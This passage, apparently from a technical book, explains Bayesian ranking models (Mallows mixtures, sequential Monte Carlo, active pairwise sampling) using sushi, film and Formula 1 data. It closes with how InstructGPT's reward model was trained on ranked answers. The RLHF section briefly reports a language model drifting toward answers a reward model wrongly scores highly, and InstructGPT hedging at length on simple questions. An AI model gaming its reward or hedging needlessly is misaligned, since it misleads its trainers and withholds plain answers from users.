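| α | 3.62 | 2.55 | 3.80 | 4.02 | 4.46 | 1.86 |
| Fatty tuna | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuna | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Shrimp | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
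| Sea eel | 4 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Salmon roe | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Tuna roll | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Squid | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Sea urchin | 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Egg | 9 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Cucumber roll | 10 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The groups differ most clearly on sea urchin. Groups 1 and 3 put it first or second, while groups 2, 4 and 5 put it last, so no single rank would suit most people. Sea eel ranges from second place to last place. Fatty tuna comes first or second in every group except group 2, which prefers shrimp, eel and egg to all the tuna dishes.

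Most people had a high probability of belonging to one group. Group 6 is the largest and by far the loosest, with α = 1.86. Swapping two neighbouring items in this group multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.69, compared with 0.41 in group 5. Some people may be in group 6 because they fit none of the tighter groups, rather than because they share a taste.

The shares also depend heavily on the prior, which added as many imaginary people as real ones, about 833 per group. Subtracting the imaginary people suggests that group 6 contained about 39% of the real people and group 3 only about 5%.

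Lu and Boutilier (2011), in *Learning Mallows Models with Pairwise Preferences*, had earlier found six groups in the same survey. They used the Kendall distance and an algorithm that searches for the most likely parameter values without estimating their uncertainty. They fitted models with different numbers of groups to 3,500 people and checked how probable the rankings of the other 1,500 were under each model, rather than looking for a bend. This is a fairer test, because extra groups that only fit chance patterns in the first set of people do not help to predict the rankings of the second.

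Some of the groups are similar in both analyses. Group 5's ranking matches one of Lu and Boutilier's except that two neighbouring items are swapped, and group 4's matches another except for the position of sea eel. Group 2 also has a clear counterpart, which begins with shrimp and eel and ends with salmon roe and sea urchin. Groups 3 and 6 have no match this close. The group sizes also differ, since each of Lu and Boutilier's groups contains between 15% and 18% of the people. A group that appears under both methods is more likely to reflect a real taste than one that depends on the choice of distance or prior.

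Lu and Boutilier also noticed that groups tend to rank salmon roe and sea urchin either both high or both low, and suggested that both are unusual kinds of seafood. Group 4 and its counterpart, however, rank salmon roe second and sea urchin last.

### Five groups of film raters

MovieLens, a website that recommends films, has published ratings from 6,040 users. Vitelli and colleagues used the 200 films with the most ratings and the 6,004 users who had rated at least three of them. These users had rated an average of 30 of the 200 films.

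The researchers turned these 1-to-5 ratings into pairwise comparisons. A film counts as preferred to every film that the same user rated lower, and two films with equal ratings give no comparison. This discards the size of the difference but never produces circular preferences. Someone who rated 30 films supplies at most 435 of the 19,900 possible comparisons, so the sampler has to fill in most of each user's latent ranking.

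The count of contradicted preferences had two possible bends, at five and eleven groups. To choose between them, the researchers tested the model's predictions. Before fitting the model, they removed one film at random from each user's ratings and noted how the user had rated it relative to another film. They then calculated the probability of the correct order under the fitted model.

With five groups, the median of these probabilities was 0.82, and 88% of users had a probability above 0.5. With eleven groups, the median was 0.80. Vitelli and colleagues attribute the small drop to overfitting, meaning that some of the extra groups captured chance patterns. Using nearly the same data, Lu and Boutilier had tested different numbers of groups on users whose ratings they left out of the fitting, and found that five and ten worked best.

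The table shows the five groups. As with the listeners' questionnaires, the information about age and sex in the last column was not used in the fitting.

| Group | Share | α | First four films | Users more common than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 2.53 | *A Christmas Story*, *Schindler's List*, *The Godfather*, *Casablanca* | Women, over 45 |
| 2 | 22% | 3.33 | *Citizen Kane*, *The Godfather*, *Pulp Fiction*, *Dr. Strangelove* | Men |
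| 3 | 16% | 2.58 | *The Sting*, *Dr. Strangelove*, *2001*, *The Maltese Falcon* | None reported |
| 4 | 15% | 1.87 | The first *Indiana Jones*, *A Christmas Story*, *Star Wars*, *The Princess Bride* | Women, under 35 |
| 5 | 16% | 2.68 | *The Shawshank Redemption*, the first *Indiana Jones*, *Braveheart*, *Star Wars* | Men |

The groups' contribution to the predictions is hard to judge because Vitelli and colleagues do not report the result for a single group, or for a simple rule such as always choosing the film with the higher average rating. Such a rule might also do well, since many people agree that some films are better than others. The predictions were about as good for users with few ratings as for those with many, which suggests that they relied more on shared opinions than on each user's own ratings.

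### Calibration of the predicted preferences

Vitelli and colleagues simulated full rankings of 15 items for 200 people in three groups, each with α = 4. Each person then revealed, on average, about 20 of the 105 pairwise comparisons. The researchers fitted one to six groups, and both of their measures had a clear bend at three.

They then predicted every preference that a person had neither stated nor implied, always choosing the order with the higher probability. The predictions were correct 75% of the time with one group, 79.1% with three, and 79% with five. Assuming too few groups therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, while adding two unnecessary groups barely changed it.

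The researchers also checked whether the probabilities were calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. They sorted the predictions into bands by probability and counted the correct ones in each band. In the band from 0.70 to 0.75, 74% were correct with one group, 73% with three and 75% with five, and the other bands matched their predicted probabilities similarly well. Percentages well below the predicted probabilities would have meant the model was overconfident, and percentages well above them would have meant it was too cautious.

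Adding groups made the predictions more definite without making them overconfident. The one-group model was also calibrated, but more of its probabilities were close to 0.5, which made them less useful. A model that gave every ordering a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but a shop could learn nothing about its customers from it.

With about ten comparisons per person, the three-group model was still calibrated, and 76.8% of its predictions were correct. Its accuracy was slightly better than that of the one-group model with twice as many comparisons, though the two tests did not cover exactly the same pairs.

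The researchers generated the data behind these results from the mixture model, using the same distance as in the analysis, and a Bayesian model should be well calibrated on data that follow its own assumptions. The one-group result is more informative, because the one-group model's probabilities were reliable even though it was wrong about the population. But the simulated people never made a mistake, and every group had the same level of agreement, so the test provides little evidence about how the method would perform on real people who answer carelessly or fit no group.

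Vitelli and colleagues report no calibration check for the film data, but their figures suggest that the predictions were somewhat too cautious. The more probable order was correct for 88% of users, so calibrated predictions would have given that order an average probability of about 0.88. But for half of the users, the correct order had a predicted probability below 0.82, which makes an average of 0.88 unlikely, though possible.

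### Inferring the number of groups

Zuccato and colleagues propose using a nonparametric mixture instead of looking for a bend. In this mixture, the number of groups can change while the sampler runs. Li and colleagues propose a similar way of grouping assessors for their partial-order model.

The computer considers one person at a time. The person can join an existing group or start a new one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

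- existing group c: (number of other members) × P(R | ρ_c, α_c)
- new group: ψ × 1/n!

The number ψ controls how readily new groups form. The factor 1/n! arises because a new group could have any consensus ranking, and averaging over all of them makes every individual ranking equally likely.

Suppose ten people form a group with the consensus ABC, each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability, and ψ is 1. Someone else with the ranking ABC has a weight of 10 × 0.38 = 3.8 for joining the group and 1/6 for starting a new one, so a new group forms with probability 0.04. Someone with the ranking CBA has a joining weight of 10 × 0.048 = 0.48, which raises the probability of a new group to 0.26. The new group begins with a consensus drawn from around its founder's ranking, and it disappears if its last member leaves.

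Because groups appear and disappear during the run, renumbering them afterwards no longer works. Zuccato and colleagues record, for each pair of people, the share of rounds in which both were in the same group, which doesn't depend on the numbering. They then use a standard clustering method to divide the people into a fixed set of groups based on these shares, and calculate a consensus for each group. Counting the groups in each round tends to give too high a number, because it includes small groups that soon disappear.

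They tested the method on 60 simulated data sets, each with 30 items and 100 people in three groups. In half of the data sets, people listed their top items, eight on average. In the other half, each person made about 30 pairwise comparisons.

| Data | New method found three groups | Bend at three groups | Bend elsewhere | No clear bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top lists | 28 of 30 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
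| Pairwise comparisons | 26 of 30 | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The new method was better at estimating the number of groups, but not at assigning people to them. In the data sets where it found three groups, the researchers compared it with an ordinary mixture set to three. The two methods were equally accurate at placing people and differed on only three or four people in a hundred. The new method's advantage is that users don't have to know the right number of groups in advance. It does require a value for ψ, which the researchers set at 0.025. At that value, the prior mean is only 1.1 groups among 100 people, so the evidence for three groups came from the rankings.

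Zuccato and colleagues also analysed a small part of the film data, covering 206 users and 50 films. For the ordinary mixture, the curve used to choose the number of groups had possible bends at two, six and eight. The new method gave two groups a probability of about 98%. The standard way of dividing people into groups failed to find a meaningful division, so the researchers tried two others, which agreed on all but eight users. One group was older (32 on average, against 26) and had a larger share of women (30%, against 12%).

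The new method predicted preferences about as well as an ordinary mixture with two groups, with a median probability of a correct order of 0.71 compared with 0.70. Both figures are well below the 0.82 that Vitelli and colleagues obtained, probably in part because Zuccato and colleagues had far fewer users to learn from. They had also selected the films whose ratings varied most, which makes people's preferences harder to predict.

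Finding two groups here is consistent with finding five earlier, because a small sample may contain too few people from a minor group to set them apart. The number of groups found therefore depends on the data and may differ from the number of tastes that exist. The new sampler runs more slowly than the ordinary one, which may limit its use on larger samples.

### Reporting a distribution of rankings

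Clémençon and Irurozki (2026), in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*, argue that a single ranking is often far too crude a summary. They propose reporting a consensus ranking distribution, which is a short list of rankings, each with the share of people it represents. For the 100 people in the first example, it would be "ABC, 60%; CBA, 40%". A restaurant can use the list directly by offering something for each group, but an election, or the training of one AI model on annotators who disagree, still has to produce a single outcome.

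Their method starts with everyone in one group and divides people by whether they rank item i above item j. It tries the available pairs and picks the one that leaves the least disagreement within the two resulting groups. It then divides each group in the same way until disagreement falls below a chosen limit, and represents each final group by the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to its members' rankings. The method does not assume that rankings follow a Mallows distribution.

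In the example, dividing people by whether they rank A above B separates the two camps in one step. The average distance between a person's ranking and the ranking that represents them falls from 1.2 to 0. With real data, each further division also reduces this distance but leaves fewer people from whom to estimate each ranking. If people were divided until everyone had a separate entry, the list would just repeat the data.

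Clémençon and Irurozki tested the method on simulated rankings of 50 items from eight tight Mallows groups. Disagreement within the groups barely fell further once the method had found all eight. Choosing the number of groups from such a plateau takes the same kind of judgement as looking for a bend. They also describe an automatic rule that penalizes each additional consensus ranking, but someone has to set the size of the penalty.

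A faster version of the method picks the question that divides people most evenly. With 150 items, it took about 15 seconds on an ordinary computer, while the full search took more than 15 minutes. Both ended with similar levels of disagreement.

The groups are easy to describe because a few preferences, such as sea urchin over egg, define each one. But a person who misreports one of those preferences ends up in the wrong group, even if the rest of their ranking fits another group well. The Mallows mixture uses the whole ranking and can give someone a 60% chance of belonging to one group and a 40% chance of belonging to another. It can also work with a few comparisons per person, whereas Clémençon and Irurozki define their method for complete rankings.

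## Updating the ranking after each Formula 1 race

The rankings of beaches, genes, sounds, sushi and films all came from data that were complete before the analysis began. In other applications, judgements keep arriving and people want an up-to-date ranking each time. In Formula 1, for example, every race ends with a new ranking of the drivers. In *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model*, Sørensen, Stein and colleagues (2024) analysed the 68 races from 2022 to 2024. They treated each race as an assessor who ranks 16 drivers and updated the consensus after every race.

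After each race, an MCMC sampler has to run its random walk again on all the data, because its recorded rounds are a sample from the posterior given only the earlier races. Starting where the last walk ended would shorten the burn-in, but the walk would still need thousands of new rounds. Each run also takes longer as data accumulate, so the total time grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. Sequential Monte Carlo instead keeps the old sample and changes the weight of each part.

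### Reweighting the candidates

The algorithm starts with many equally weighted candidates, called particles, drawn from the prior. Each candidate consists of a possible consensus ranking and a value of α. When a race result arrives, the algorithm multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that result under that candidate's ranking and α, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

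Three drivers have six possible consensus rankings. Suppose again that α is known and each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability. The first race ends ABC, the second BAC and the third ABC.

| Candidate | Weight after ABC | Probability of BAC | Weight after BAC | Weight after second ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.381 | 0.190 | 0.381 | 0.584 |
| ACB | 0.190 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| BAC | 0.190 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.292 |
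| BCA | 0.095 | 0.190 | 0.095 | 0.037 |
| CAB | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| CBA | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

For candidate ABC, the second race gives 0.381 × 0.190 = 0.073. The six products add up to 0.190, so the new weight is 0.073/0.190, or 0.381. The computer doesn't have to process the first race again, because the weights already include its effect.

Sixteen drivers have 21 trillion possible rankings, so even 100,000 candidates cover almost none of them. After a few races, a handful of candidates would have nearly all the weight. The algorithm detects this using the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of candidates when all weights are equal, and 1 when one candidate has all the weight. In the example, it falls from 6 to 4.2, then 3.2, then 2.3.

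The computer resamples when the effective sample size drops below half the number of candidates, as it does here after the third race. It draws a new set of candidates at random in proportion to their weights, then makes the weights equal again. ABC would probably appear three or four times in the new set, and CBA would probably not appear at all.

Copies add no information, so the computer then refreshes every candidate with MCMC moves. It proposes a new α and a swap of two neighbours in the consensus, then accepts or rejects the change by the usual rule. The spread of the current candidates sets the step size for α, so the user has less tuning to do. Each refresh requires going back over all the earlier races, but refreshes become rarer as data accumulate because each new race changes the posterior less.

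### Latent rankings within each candidate

Not every driver finishes every race. If A wins and both B and C retire, the result is compatible with ABC and ACB, so its probability under the candidate ABC is 0.381 + 0.190 = 0.571. With many retirements, there are too many compatible rankings to add up, so the algorithm keeps a small sample of latent rankings for each candidate, which is why it is called nested.

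The computer draws compatible rankings at random and divides the Mallows probability of each by the probability of drawing it, as in the estimate of Z for the gene lists. Here each ranking has a 1/2 chance of being drawn, so a draw gives 0.762 or 0.381, and the average over many draws is 0.571. An estimate from a few draws is noisy, but the weights still lead to the right posterior because the estimate is correct on average.

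Too much noise in the estimates still makes most of the refreshing moves fail, because a candidate whose estimate is high by chance is hard to replace. When fewer than 20% of the moves succeed, the algorithm doubles the number of latent rankings per candidate.

### The marginal likelihood

The same calculation yields the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to all the data, averaged over its prior. The model's predicted probability for each race result is the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities for that result, using the weights from before the race. In the example these predictions are 0.167, 0.190 and 0.248, and their product, the marginal likelihood, is 0.0079. A model in which every finishing order is equally likely gives (1/6)³ = 0.0046. The three results are therefore 1.7 times as probable under the Mallows model, which is weak evidence in its favour.

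MCMC doesn't directly provide the marginal likelihood, which is one reason why researchers chose the number of groups of sushi eaters by looking for a bend in a curve. The marginal likelihood should offer a more principled choice, because a model with unnecessary groups spreads its prior over more possibilities but fits the data only slightly better.

Sørensen and colleagues tested this on simulated rankings of five items from two groups with opposite tastes. With 1,000 people, the marginal likelihood rose sharply from one group to two and then stayed flat. With 200 people, it kept rising after two groups in all ten data sets, so choosing the highest value would have given too many groups. The researchers attribute this to noise in the estimate. But noise alone should sometimes have favoured the smaller model, so the estimate may also be biased in a way that depends on the number of groups.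 In both cases the curve visibly bent at two groups, the correct number, but the analyst still has to judge where the bend is.

### Listing every compatible ranking

Pairwise comparisons are harder to process sequentially than race results. The MCMC sampler needs only one ranking that fits a person's answers to start, and then changes it a little at a time. The sequential algorithm has to draw new compatible rankings from scratch and compute the probability of each draw, so it lists all the orderings of the compared items that fit the answers. Nobody knows a fast general method for counting such orderings.

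The difficulty of the computation depends on the pattern of answers. Sørensen and colleagues took the beach data and added each person's comparisons one at a time. The number of possible orderings is small at first because few beaches have been compared, can become very large as more are added, and falls again once many comparisons have ruled most orderings out. The average time per person peaked at 4.75 seconds, after 14 comparisons, and one person's 13 comparisons took 137 seconds. Ballots from 30 elections with up to 23 candidates took far less time, averaging 0.04 milliseconds.

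The version of the model that allows mistakes needs no list, since every ranking is possible. But a ranking drawn at random from the 1.3 trillion orders of fifteen beaches will usually contradict many of a person's answers, so this version would probably need a great many draws.

With many items, one still has to estimate Z in advance, although exact counts for Spearman's distance are now available for up to 20 items, rather than 14. The researchers tested the full algorithm with between five and 16 items.

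### Speed and accuracy in simulations

The researchers simulated people arriving one at a time. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the time needed to rerun MCMC after every arrival, assuming each run takes time proportional to the number of people so far.

| Data | People | Sequential algorithm, all updates | One MCMC run at the end | MCMC after every arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
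| Complete rankings of 10 items | 1,000 | 16.5 seconds on 8 cores | 3.2 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Top three of 10 items | 200 | 14–17 minutes on 20 cores | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Four comparisons among 5 items | 200 | 2 minutes on 30 processors | 7.3 seconds | 12 minutes |

MCMC was always faster for a single analysis of finished data. The sequential algorithm is much faster when rankings are complete and updates are frequent, but it can lose that advantage when most ranks are missing. In a timing test with up to 90 people, it was faster than repeated MCMC with complete rankings and top-five lists. With top-three lists, its running time grew more quickly than that of repeated MCMC because it had to keep doubling the number of latent rankings.

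The two methods gave similar but not identical results. In the test with pairwise comparisons, the true α was 1.5, and the average estimate was 1.65 for the sequential algorithm and 1.54 for MCMC. Even after about 80 answers per pair of items, the posterior assigned a higher probability to the wrong order of the top two items in three of the 30 data sets. In every data set, the posterior probability that the first item ranked above the third was close to 1.

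### Three seasons of races

The Formula 1 analysis covers the 16 drivers who finished at least 50 of the 68 races. In each race, drivers who retired, were disqualified or did not start are placed below the finishers in an unknown order. This affects 12.7% of the ranks. Sørensen and colleagues used the footrule distance and 100,000 candidates, initially with ten latent rankings each. Repeated runs gave essentially the same results.

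Charles Leclerc led the consensus for the first eight races, though his probability of being first varied between 0.16 and 0.76. Max Verstappen then took the lead with a probability of 0.91, and his probability stayed above 0.99 from the thirteenth race onward. Most of the large changes in the order came in the first ten races, while the uniform prior still mattered.

After the final race, α was 2.7, with an interval from 2.6 to 2.8. (The paper reports 0.170 because its formula doesn't divide α by the number of drivers.) Swapping two neighbouring drivers in a ranking that otherwise matches the consensus multiplies its probability by 0.71, and swapping the first and last multiplies it by 0.006. Neighbouring drivers therefore often finish in the reverse of their consensus order, but the best and worst drivers rarely trade places.

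The model assumes that one true ranking held for all three seasons, so a race from early 2022 counts as much as the latest one. Leclerc's later results cast some doubt on this assumption. He was eighth in the consensus after 54 races and fourth after 68. Either several drivers in the middle were so evenly matched that 14 races could reorder them, or Leclerc and his car had improved, in which case the consensus lags behind his current form. The researchers suggest extending the model to let the consensus change over time. Their choice of drivers also relied on hindsight, since nobody knew in 2022 who would finish 50 races.

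### Choosing the next comparison

Nobody chooses which drivers finish a race, but someone who runs a survey can choose the next question. Sørensen and colleagues propose using their algorithm for this, without having tried it. Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, use a rule that selects the pair with the largest expected information gain:

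I(A, B) = P(A ≻ B) · D(posterior after A ≻ B ‖ current posterior) + P(B ≻ A) · D(posterior after B ≻ A ‖ current posterior)

Here D(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log₂(p/q) measures, in bits, how far an answer would move the posterior. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the rule weights each possible answer by its predicted probability.

In the three-item example, after one person has said A ≻ B, asking a second person the same question has an expected gain of 0.104 bits. Asking about A and C, or about B and C, has an expected gain of 0.119 bits, so the rule selects a pair that includes C, which nobody has judged yet. Later, when some pairs are practically settled, it mostly selects pairs of items that are close together.

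The rule needs a hypothetical posterior for every answer to every pair, which means 90 posteriors per question with ten items. Running MCMC for each would be far too slow, as Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. It is much easier to take a set of weighted candidates and reweight them as if each answer had arrived. However, the algorithm of Sørensen and colleagues lets each person enter only once, so it could choose a question for each new person, but not a series of questions for the same person that depend on earlier answers.

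In a simulation with 200 items, Mikhailiuk and colleagues' method of choosing pairs by information gain needed 7,065 comparisons to reach a set accuracy, while the next-best method needed 10,550. At five seconds per comparison, that is 9.8 hours instead of 14.6. With 20 items, the time fell from 120 minutes to 40. But the next-best method also chose its pairs by information gain, so these figures don't measure the saving over random pairs. They also measure how quickly the scores became accurate. When only the order mattered, rules based on information gain had no clear advantage over simple sorting methods, which compare items that currently look similar.

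Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, favour sorting more strongly. They simulated judges who compared 8, 16 or 32 items and gave the wrong answer 10% to 40% of the time. Pairing items with similar running scores, while comparing every item in each round, consistently produced the most accurate rankings. They suggest that noisy answers make predictions of information gain less reliable. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs.

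Noise also mattered in simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, which used a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model with 5 to 25 items. At low and moderate noise, the best rule was to ask about the pair whose order was most uncertain. At the highest noise level, a rule designed to separate the items' scores did better. The order of two nearly equal items can stay uncertain however often people compare them, so a rule that selects the most uncertain pair may waste questions on them.

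Such rules also leave many pairs uncompared. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, the rule based on uncertainty selected only 49% of the pairs. The researchers' proof that the ranking converges to the true one requires every pair to keep being selected, so they tried picking a random pair 20% of the time, which raised the share to 72%. In their tests, the ranking also converged without these random picks.

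Choosing questions based on earlier answers makes raw win rates misleading, because some items face much closer rivals than others. A Bayesian posterior needs no correction for this if the choice of questions depends only on the recorded answers and the model is right. This adaptive collection is already common when people rank language models, since human judgements are slow and expensive. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a way to combine such judgements with cheaper ratings from AI judges, which can differ systematically from human preferences.

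### How many answers are needed

If people give complete rankings, only a few are needed to recover the consensus. Suppose that each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability, so that people agree with the consensus on neighbouring items two thirds of the time. By a standard bound, a majority of N people gets such a pair wrong with probability at most exp(−N/18). Getting all 105 pairs of 15 items right with 95% probability then takes at most 138 rankings. For the 11,175 pairs of 150 items, it takes at most 222. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020) uses this argument to explain why the number of rankings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. The argument assumes that the penalty per reversed pair stays the same as items are added. At a fixed α, that penalty shrinks, so the number of rankings needed would grow much faster.

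Partial answers change the calculation, because the result depends on how often each pair appears together. *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (2020) proves that if many neighbouring pairs have seldom appeared in the same list, no method can identify the consensus with confidence. If each person compared only one pair of the 15 items, getting 138 votes on every pair would require about 14,500 people.

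Choosing comparisons actively reduces the number needed by skipping pairs whose order follows from other answers, as a sorting program does. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that collecting comparisons at random can be quite inefficient for this reason. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) cites an active method that needs on the order of n log n comparisons for n items, and a passive one that needs on the order of n². For 200 items, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,500 comparisons for the active method and 40,000 for the passive one.

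Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, ask how much depends on the form of the answer. In their model each item has a hidden score, and a person ranks the items after random noise with variance at most V has shifted every score. The aim is a ranking that puts two items in the wrong order only if their scores differ by less than ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of answers needed in the worst case is

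- V/ε² if each answer ranks all the items;
- V/(P_min · ε²) if each answer names only the favourite, where P_min is the probability that the least popular item wins.

Alovisetti and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in either case. Halving ε quadruples the number of answers needed. If each answer names only the favourite, the number needed rises by at least a factor of n, since P_min cannot exceed 1/n, and usually by much more. If the weakest of 16 drivers won one race in a thousand, a list of winners would have to be roughly a thousand times as long as a list of full results to place that driver equally well. These results assume that every answer concerns all the items, and Alovisetti and colleagues leave open what a learner could gain by choosing which items to show.

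## Training a language model on ranked answers

In 2022, OpenAI used human rankings to train InstructGPT, a family of language models that follow instructions. The items were answers to a prompt, the text a user sends to the model. The assessors, whom AI developers call annotators, were about 40 contractors. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that had learned only to predict the next word of a text and often failed to do what people asked. In one example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the prompt asks, in French, for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

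The beach experiment produced a ranking of fifteen pictures. OpenAI instead needed rankings to train a network that could judge answers nobody had ranked, because users would send new prompts and receive new answers.

### From rankings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as OpenAI used it, had three steps:

1. Annotators wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
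2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers, most of them written by the imitating model. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict which answers annotators prefer.
3. The language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, for a total of 256,000 answers. The reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

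In the third step, a language model can drift towards odd answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from each score. The penalty was β = 0.02 times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the imitating model.

Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7 before they ranked the answers, and they could declare ties. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The full set of rankings therefore held between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the tied ones, which the researchers dropped. For each prompt x, the reward model r had the loss

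loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] · Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The sum runs over the pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the other. The term σ(…) is the Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator prefers y_w. A pair adds 0.69 to the sum if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer's score is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

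At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through them. Each answer appears in K − 1 pairs, so the model was trained on the same text up to eight times. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together stopped the overfitting. It also saved computing time, since the model scored each answer only once.

Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters to GPT-3's. But the reward model also learned from the instructions that OpenAI gave the annotators. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they told annotators to reward humility.

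### How far the annotators agreed

Annotators on the training team agreed with each other about which answer was better 72.6% of the time. Annotators in a separate group, who had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI had selected the training team partly for agreeing with its researchers' rankings, so these rates may not apply to the public.

To test whether a reward model could predict the preferences of new people, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the left-out group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for the annotators in their training data.

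A model with 72.4% accuracy may still have room to improve, even when people agree with each other only 72.6% of the time. If every pair of answers divides annotators 84 to 16, two annotators agree 73% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's answer matches a randomly chosen annotator 84% of the time. If annotators are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 73% of the time, but no model can exceed 73% accuracy. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, and neither could the training data, because most comparisons had only one annotator for reasons of cost.

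### Preference data since InstructGPT

The basic procedure has changed little. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still describes RLHF as the dominant way to align language models with human goals. It outlines a process that includes combining annotators' rankings, for example by majority rule, before training the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says preference data can now include ratings, written critiques and judgements on specific rules, but pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and suit models like Bradley–Terry.

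*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that language models now also act as annotators. Another change is direct preference optimization, in which developers train the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025).

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, argue that splitting a ranking into pairs loses information about the ranking as a whole, so they train language models on whole rankings of any length. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, note that earlier performance guarantees did not improve as ranked lists grew longer, and could even get worse. They prove a guarantee that improves with list length.

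An earlier experiment on simulated driving and moon landing suggested the same conclusion. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), learning a reward function from rankings of three options was as fast as learning it from choices of a favourite from five.

### Comparisons or absolute scores

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators both rate and rank answers, but trained the reward model only on the rankings. The usual reason for using rankings is that people find it far easier to say which answer they prefer than to give calibrated scores. One annotator's 5 may be another's 6, and someone may grade more strictly after a run of good answers. Such differences in strictness don't affect a comparison if they apply equally to both answers. The claim that comparing is easier is plausible, but Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state it as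 a premise in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* and don't test it. Ouyang and colleagues had the data to compare the two methods but do not report whether a reward model trained on the ratings would have done worse.

Comparisons also lose information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that the training loss shows which answer should score higher but not whether either is good, so one answer still wins when both are false. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt also leaves every predicted preference unchanged. This does no harm when training a language model to choose among answers to that prompt. But a score of 2 may mean "excellent" for one prompt and "bad" for another, so a developer cannot use a fixed threshold to block poor answers.

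Several methods recover an absolute scale. Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which *InstructionCP* (2024) mentions, uses no pairs, only a label for whether each answer is desirable. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels such as good, normal and bad to the pairs. Its reward model estimates a mean and a variance for each answer, and pairs alone cannot determine both. Most preference datasets lack such labels, so the researchers derive them from another reward model or from ratings by people or language models.

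Sun and colleagues suggest comparing answers to different prompts, which would link the prompts' scales. They find no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. Still, annotators may find it hard to say whether a recipe is better than a poem.

### Reward models and consensus rankings

Reward-model training usually ignores who gave each judgement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure as averaging annotators' preferences into one win probability for each pair of answers, then fitting a single score to those averages. Averaging can hide opposed tastes, as with the two judges of roast pork. According to Sun and colleagues, the procedure assumes that each annotator's view of an answer differs from its true score by a personal bias, and that the difference in bias between two answers is drawn afresh for each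 comparison. Someone who always prefers short answers violates this assumption, because the same bias returns every time. The Mallows model instead gives each annotator a latent ranking that all of that person's judgements must fit.

Training on pairs also treats the pairs from one ranking as separate evidence. In the three-item example, three judgements from three people gave ABC a posterior probability of 0.42, but the same judgements from one person gave it 0.38. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 such pairs, all from one person. The InstructGPT loss divides by the number of pairs, which keeps long rankings from dominating the training but also makes a ranking of nine answers count for no more than a ranking of four.

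The reward model then returns one score per answer. The gap between two scores predicts how divided annotators will be, but doesn't show how much data supports that prediction. The Mallows posterior separates disagreement among annotators from uncertainty due to limited data. Some AI training methods also infer a distribution over reward functions.

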